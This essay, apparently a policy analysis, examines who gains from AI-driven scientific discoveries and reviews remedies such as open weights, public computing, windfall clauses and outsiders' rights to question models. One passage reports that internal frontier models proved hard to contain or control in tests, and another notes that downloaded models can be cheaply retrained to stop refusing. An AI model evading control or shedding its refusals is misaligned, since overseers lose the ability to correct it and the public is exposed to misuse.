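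Four cases are too few to show how long a secret lead typically lasts, and nobody can count the secrets agencies still keep. But a lead should be shorter when more people are looking for the same discovery. Suppose any one group would need 12 years on average to make a discovery, and is equally likely to succeed at any time. If three groups worked separately, the first success would come after an average of four years, and with 24 groups it would come after six months. Few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas any company with a strong model can now set thousands of agents to work on it.

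After the December announcements, all of them also knew that there was something to find. A rumour alone had prompted OpenAI to start working on the Millennium problems in September. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses within a few months of each other, so neither probably had a long lead, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

### Keeping the best models inside

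Leads could last longer if companies stopped releasing their strongest models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed these models could be safely released. It said both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

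OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Keeping a dangerous model internal would stop criminals from renting it. But if the company's staff kept using it for research, they would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Outsiders would also find it harder to question the model's discoveries or judge how far ahead the company was. Pausing training, or keeping the model from staff as well, would avoid giving insiders this advantage.

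### What stands in a leader's way

Rival companies have so far kept public leads short, as on the Riemann hypothesis. Open-weight models follow some months later, and no company can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. This makes permanent dominance less likely, but a lead of a few months might be enough to steal a government's files or buy the best sites for power stations.

Physical experiments slow a leader down too. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model of research, an immediate tenfold speed-up takes about 22 times as much effort, because researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work. If physical labour and equipment have a 30% weight in research and don't grow, the same tenfold speed-up takes about 80 times as much thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than that.

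But their formula lets extra thinking make up for missing experiments without limit. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link models it can't, because the slowest step limits overall progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reuse old data, run simulations and design much better experiments. They also point out that slow progress in medicine wouldn't hold back mathematics or computer science. Their reply is convincing for code-breaking, but less so for new weapons, which somebody has to build and test.

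Governments can also overrule AI companies. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

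The state's power over the company also has limits. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case.

The government also has less visible powers. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, almost a secret system of regulation. This limits what companies can do with a lead, but it doesn't spread the power to anyone else. If the NSA sees every important finding first, the lead passes to an agency that also spies on other countries. The NSA did warn the public in December, sooner than the companies had expected, which is some evidence that it doesn't keep everything it learns secret, though outsiders can't tell what it decided not to mention.

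The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are sceptical of predictions that AI will suddenly transform society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they trace such predictions to the science fiction of the 1990s. They see a large language model as a social technology that reorganises relationships among people, as markets and bureaucracies do, and think it is a mistake to see such models as independent agents in the making. In their view, a model connects its users with the people who wrote the text it learned from, and its effects will depend on how it interacts with complicated human institutions.

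Farrell and Shalizi deliberately play down scientific uses such as protein folding, so they don't directly address power gained from discoveries. They wrote in May 2026, before AI solved Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis. Those proofs make it hard to accept their claim that language models produce text that only loosely approximates human reasoning.

But their point about institutions still applies. A company that could break a cipher would also have to intercept messages, work out which ones mattered and act on them. Intelligence agencies have the equipment, analysts and legal powers to do this, and AI companies mostly don't.

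### Signs of a growing or shrinking lead

The delay between a model's first internal use and its public release is fairly easy to track. For Astra in the summer of 2026, it was probably not much more than a month. If the delay grew to a year and no competitor released anything similar, the leading company would be getting further ahead of everyone else.

The time it takes others to repeat a secret discovery would be better evidence, since companies can delay a release for many reasons. Once the world has moved to safer methods, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the dates when they found the cryptographic weaknesses, and historians could add them to the table that begins with Ellis. A gap of a few weeks between the two companies would suggest that secret leads are shrinking. If no Chinese laboratory or open-weight model appeared to have found the weaknesses after two years, that would suggest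 the opposite, although a Chinese laboratory might have found them and kept quiet.

It would also be worrying if the same company led each new generation of models by a larger margin than the last. One would expect this if its internal models were speeding up its research more than its rivals' models were speeding up theirs.

Evidence of lasting power would show up in contracts and property. A government that buys AI from several companies, and has staff who can test it, could drop a supplier that misled it. But a government that had moved its records, advisers and weapons onto one company's models might be unable to switch for years, even after three other companies were selling equally good models.

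## What would spread the gains and the ability to interpret?

Governments and research funders could reduce that kind of dependence by giving more people access to strong models, sharing the profits, or making AI results easier to question. The best evidence is about access. Biologists have twice had to use an important research tool under company restrictions that later ended, and economists have measured what changed.

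### When closed research tools opened

In 1999 the company Celera set out to sequence all human DNA before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. The public project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera released a draft in 2001, but attached conditions to the genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use them for non-commercial research and publish the results. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a licence. The conditions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced them all.

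Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed the 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each gene's links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But the public project had started with medically promising genes, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's may have been less interesting to begin with. After allowing for how much scientists had already written about each gene, Williams estimates that later research and products fell by 20 to 30%.

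A comparison among Celera's own genes is more convincing. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest didn't predict which were sequenced first. The yearly number of papers on the later group soon caught up, but knowledge of what those genes do lagged for years, as if scientists had lost a year of research to the extra year of restrictions and never made it up.

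After Celera entered the race, the public project brought its target forward from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit the competition. Williams therefore leaves open whether the world would have been better off without Celera, but suggests that a lump-sum payment to the company might have been better than letting it restrict the data.

The other case concerns laboratory mice, where DuPont, the chemical company, controlled patents on two ways of engineering them. Oncomice carry inserted genes that make them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in a single organ. DuPont's licences required laboratories to report their progress every year, limit sharing with colleagues and give DuPont a share of any resulting product. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that gave academics a simple, free licence and ended DuPont's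 claim on later products, and a non-profit laboratory supplied the mice.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) counted citations to the papers that first described each type of mouse. It compared Oncomice and Cre-lox mice with types that the agreements didn't affect. Most of these were "knock-out" mice, whose patent the University of Utah had never enforced. After the agreements, yearly citations to the newly opened mice rose by 21% relative to the rest. The effect grew from 15% through 2003 to 32% in 2004–2006.

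Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations to Cre-lox papers by senior scientists who had never cited that mouse rose by 25%, while citations by earlier users didn't rise. The later papers also covered more subjects that nobody had previously linked to the mouse. Citations are an imperfect measure of progress, but in this field a citation nearly always means somebody used the mouse. In the published version of the study, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016) add that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

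### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Restrictions don't always do this much harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications on human genes and found that, on average, the patents had no sizable effect on later research or investment. One plausible explanation is that a patent application makes the gene's sequence public, whereas Celera limited who could pass its data on and made companies negotiate before selling products based on it. If so, an AI company that patents a molecule may do less damage to later research than one that publishes the molecule but withholds the model.

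Of these tools, the mice are the most like an AI model, because scientists could use them to answer many different questions. DuPont's conditions also have modern counterparts. An AI company can learn more from its customers' prompts than DuPont learned from annual reports, and OpenAI's interest in fees tied to results resembles DuPont's claim on later products. Even Celera's milder terms, which allowed academic use, were associated with a large fall in research, so a non-commercial licence like the one for AlphaFold 3's parameters may not be open enough.

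But mice breed cheaply, while every query to a model uses computing power. A mouse described in 1993 was still useful in 2003, whereas few scientists would choose a ten-month-old AI model over the latest one. These studies also looked at tools that already existed, so they can't show whether a company would spend billions of dollars training a model that it would soon have to share. The finding that openness didn't reduce the creation of new mice is only mildly reassuring, because making another mouse by a known method costs far less than training a frontier model.

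The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI, but the percentages may differ. Celera's terms delayed outsiders once, whereas the delay restarts with each new generation of AI models. Outsiders who are always four to ten months behind will therefore lose some discoveries to insiders every year, even if they eventually get every model.

### Public computers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is turning the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme for sharing computers, data and models, into a permanent service. The pilot supported more than 600 research projects in its first two years. The University of California, San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run the service's new operations centre (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The centre is meant to widen access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National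 Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*).

*NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a programme that will start with ten regional hubs. NSF wants state and local governments to join these partnerships, which should help researchers outside the richest universities. NSF has also awarded $83 million for shared data systems.

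Together, these two programmes come to about 7% of the $2.6 billion over six years that a federal task force recommended for the national resource in 2023, though NSF also spends money on other computing. If NSF divides the $100 million evenly, each hub will get $10 million, enough to pay for about one and a half runs like OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes at public prices. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that hardware costs and the number of researchers who need shared computers are both growing faster than public investment.

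The Genesis Mission has more powerful machines, but outsiders' role in it is less settled. Its executive order directs the Department of Energy and the White House science office to combine federal scientific data and deploy AI agents, according to the Data Foundation's *The Genesis Mission Forum* (2026). That forum, held in April, was about how universities and non-profits could take part. The Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) cover a February meeting with universities and science philanthropies.

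Europe and the UK have focused more on large shared computers. Germany's JUPITER, which opened in September 2025 at a cost of about €500 million, has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips. For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI said in 2025 that its first Colossus data centre had about 200,000 chips. By late 2025 the European Union had also chosen 19 "AI factories", which offer researchers and companies computing time and technical help, and planned up to five much larger sites. The British government plans to expand its national AI research computing about twentyfold by 2030.

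These computers cost taxpayers a lot and soon go out of date, but few people oppose them outright. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asks governments, funders and AI developers to improve access, and *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) lists unequal infrastructure among four obstacles to AI-driven science. The other three, which more chips won't fix, are poor coordination between communities, scattered data and research priorities that don't match what scientists need.

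A bigger limitation is that universities can't run Astra on a public computer, because OpenAI doesn't give them the model's parameters. They can run only open-weight models or models they train themselves. Public computing therefore helps AI-driven science most when good open-weight models exist.

Governments could also bargain for access to closed models. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which shows that a company can put a closed model on a secure public machine. The NIH agreements are a precedent for the terms. A large funder could seek one standard licence for all academics, instead of leaving each university to negotiate its own. The licence would give the company no claim on academics' discoveries and no power to stop publication. OpenAI's free academic accounts cost taxpayers less, but the company decides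 who qualifies and can end the scheme.

### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights lowers the price of using it, keeps users' queries private, and lets researchers study its inner workings. If a company released the model behind a discovery, outsiders could query the same system that the company's staff used. Open weights are therefore one of the few remedies that could spread both the money and the ability to interpret results.

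The security objection to releasing models for download is that criminals get the same benefits. A company that sells access to its model can refuse dangerous requests and close an attacker's account. But once people have downloaded a model, they can retrain it to stop refusing, often cheaply, and the developer can't recall it.

A developer can respond by removing dangerous material from a model's training data. Moonshot did this with material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and made available to download in November. The Next Web reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot lost only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest probably remained because finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as finding any other bug.

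The method may work better in biology, where an attacker needs more specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so an attacker may be able to undo much of the protection by giving the model a search engine.

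Filtering also hinders some scientific work. People who develop vaccines need to know how viruses spread, and people who defend networks need to know how attackers get in. A filtered model might be of little use to a virologist, even if it is excellent for number theory. The dangers of open models are real, even though companies that sell closed ones have a commercial reason to stress them.

As a possible compromise, companies could wait before releasing a model's weights. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which had been its best model the year before. A one-year delay would let companies earn money from each model first and give software makers time to fix the flaws the model could find. But it would leave outsiders about as far behind as Celera's terms did, and it wouldn't make knowledge about biological weapons any safer to release.

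### Sharing the profits

Access programmes help researchers, but most people will never run an AI scientist. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a way to share the gains with everyone else. An AI company would sign a contract, before it made any extraordinary profit, to give part of that profit away. In their illustrative schedule, the company gives away none of its annual profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

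World output is about $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at a profit of $120 billion, and the 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion. A company that captured 12% of the value of one year's American productivity growth would make about $1.3 trillion. It would owe:

1% × ($1,200 billion − $120 billion) + 20% × ($1,300 billion − $1,200 billion) = $30.8 billion

That is 2.4% of the profit, or a little under $4 for each person on Earth. If the company captured only 1.3% of the value, it would make $143 billion and owe $230 million. The low rates are part of the proposal's appeal, since a company that thinks vast profits are unlikely gives up little by signing and may gain goodwill. But they also mean the clause would collect almost nothing from profits that are large but still small relative to the whole world's income.

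A windfall clause would bind a company that signed it, but no leading AI company has announced signing one. Even a binding agreement may not last. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised the excess to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and investors received ordinary shares.

In return, the parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This is the largest transfer of AI wealth to a charity so far, and the foundation owns the shares outright. It has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks, but has set no timetable. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

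That first year's spending is less than 1% of the stake's 2025 value. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year. That would be $6.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply. Selling shares quickly could also lower their price. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could eventually be a lot of money, but they will choose when to give it and who receives it.

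Taxes are binding, and at the American corporate rate of 21%, the company with a $1.3 trillion profit would owe up to $273 billion, nearly nine times its payment under the windfall clause. It might owe much less, because American companies can deduct most research and equipment spending immediately. The money would also go mainly to the US government, even if half the customers lived elsewhere. Other countries have had trouble claiming a share. In January 2026 the US won an exemption for its multinationals from the main parts of a 15% global minimum tax.

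A public equity fund would give citizens a share of the companies. Sam Altman suggested one in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund that made payments to every American adult. After ten years, a fund that kept all its shares would own about 22% of each company. Companies would contribute even if they reported no profit, as long as their shares were worth something. Existing shareholders would lose the part of the company that the public gained, so they have a reason to oppose the fund.

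| Scheme | Annual payment by a company with a $1.3 trillion profit | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | $30.8 billion | Only on a company that signs |
| US corporate tax | Up to $273 billion | Yes |
| Altman's equity fund | $650 billion in shares, if the company is worth 20 times its profit | It would be, but Congress hasn't passed it |
| Founders' and charities' promises | Whatever they decide | Mostly not |

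Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would rather spread the money while the research is happening, through markets in which AI agents and human scientists pay each other for data, ideas and experiments. A laboratory could even sell a record of a failed experiment, which would save others from repeating it. These markets could direct money to people who now get little for their contributions, but nobody has tested them on a large scale. The agents would also need records of whose work they had used, which companies don't yet publish.

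None of these payments would give anyone a better explanation of a result. The OpenAI Foundation could be an exception, because it appoints the company's directors and could in theory make them open the company's records. But most of the foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board.

### Records and the right to ask questions

Publishing the prompts and transcripts behind a discovery would let outsiders see how much the staff helped, how many attempts failed and which documents the agents opened. King asks for complete provenance, a full record of where each part of a result came from. With a log of opened files, outsiders could have answered some of the questions about Buckmaster's drafts, though not whether the model had seen the drafts in training.

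The full record of a large run is too long for a person to read. OpenAI's agents wrote the equivalent of roughly 100 billion words on Navier–Stokes, which would take one person more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Outsiders would have to search the record with AI, preferably a rival company's. Most readers would get more use from a short file listing the prompts, the staff's interventions and the failed attempts, which would take very little work to produce.

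Companies object to publishing transcripts because rivals can train models on them. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. An independent reviewer could read the transcripts in confidence and answer specific questions, as a financial auditor does. This would settle disputes about credit, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewer.

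Letting outsiders question the model would help more with interpretation, because they could ask about things its makers never thought to test. If a company gave 50 outside researchers 100 agent-hours each with the model that found the Navier–Stokes proof, the time would cost $37,000 at $7.40 an hour, or about 0.6% of the estimated price of the original run. If the model were too dangerous to share, the company's staff could enter the researchers' questions and publish every answer.

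The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a legal precedent by giving approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. No comparable law covers the models behind scientific results. A right to question a model would also be of little use if the company had deleted it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to question those models later, but Anthropic hasn't promised to give outsiders access.

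Journals could make questioning a condition of publication. Nature's decision to publish AlphaFold 3 without its code suggests that a journal may not enforce such a condition when it badly wants to publish a company's result. Companies would find it harder to resist a rule shared by several leading journals, though they could still announce discoveries on their own websites.

### Paying and requiring people to explain

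Somebody has to write the explanations, but the rewards are small. The American Mathematical Society's Steele Prize for exposition is worth $5,000, compared with $1 million for a Millennium Prize. For a tenth of the estimated cost of its Navier–Stokes run, an AI company could pay four mathematicians $150,000 each to spend a year simplifying the proof and teaching it. They would be more credible if a university or foundation chose them, because a company might prefer people who admire its work.

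There is no controlled evidence that such grants would work. But experts can make an AI proof much easier to follow within weeks or months, as Kun and Thom did in their follow-up to the proof about nonsofic groups and Alman and Vassilevska Williams did in their paper on 3SUM. Money won't always be enough, since Krenn's own group couldn't explain his detector designs.

Terence Tao has proposed requiring people who put their names on an AI-assisted result to be able to give an expert-level talk about it. With this test, a student could not satisfy the Leiden Declaration's rule of human authorship just by signing a model's answer. The test would also guarantee that at least one person knew the reasons for a published claim. A student who learned the proof from an AI tutor and then answered specialists' questions would rightly pass.

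The requirement would be easy to apply in mathematics, where seminars already exist. Its main drawback is that nobody could yet sign a proof like the 250,000-page one of the Riemann hypothesis. It would be a mistake to keep such a proof from other researchers until someone understood it, so a journal could publish it as a checked result without an author and give authorship later to whoever could explain it. Companies that sign papers with their own names would probably object.

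The talk requirement doesn't make interpreters independent. An AI company could meet it by sending an employee who had spent a month questioning an internal model, and the audience might have no way to challenge what the employee said about the model. The rule would then produce the kind of expert that people who worry about a priesthood fear. The requirement works best alongside a right for outsiders to question the model themselves.

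Institutions have begun to discuss rules like these. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), a policy playbook published in October, groups its recommendations under infrastructure, data governance and privacy, and scientific trustworthiness. Its 47 participants, from seven countries, included people from universities, governments and technology companies. They considered how public institutions could secure lasting access to computing and technical experts, and how researchers could record where results came from when AI systems change so quickly. They also considered how to use AI without weakening the human skills that later discoveries will need.

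The Aspen Institute then asked a separate group of reviewers whether policymakers could realistically adopt the recommendations. This review makes the recommendations more practical than most, but it didn't test whether they would work. Sharing the profits isn't one of the three themes. In the US, more detailed standards may come from the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science*, which is still being set up and plans public sessions on transparency, authorship and peer review.

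### What each remedy leaves alone

Taxes, windfall clauses and charitable foundations spread money but not the ability to interpret results, while transcripts, questioning rights and Tao's talks help more people interpret results without sharing the money. In the bridge example, a dividend from a public equity fund might pay for new bearings, but the county could still be replacing the wrong part. A right to question the company's model would probably reveal the mistake, but the company would still keep its whole fee.

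Cheap access to older models does more to spread the financial gains than the ability to interpret results, because researchers still can't access the newer model behind someone else's discovery. Open weights can help spread both if companies release the models that made the discoveries and universities have the computers to run them. Releasing weights is also the hardest remedy to reverse if it turns out to be a mistake.

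For fields where a public release would be too dangerous, the best first step is probably to give outsiders a supervised right to question the model, because this costs little and exposes no weights. Companies have few reasons to offer it unless somebody with money insists. The Human Genome Project faced a similar problem, since scientists might have preferred to keep their data for a while. Williams notes that those who broke its 24-hour rule could expect it to count against them when they next applied for a grant. Funders of AI-driven science could likewise pay only for results whose prompts are public and whose model outsiders can question. Such a rule would cover a university team that spends its grant on GPT-5.5 Pro, but it would not have covered OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, which needed no grant.
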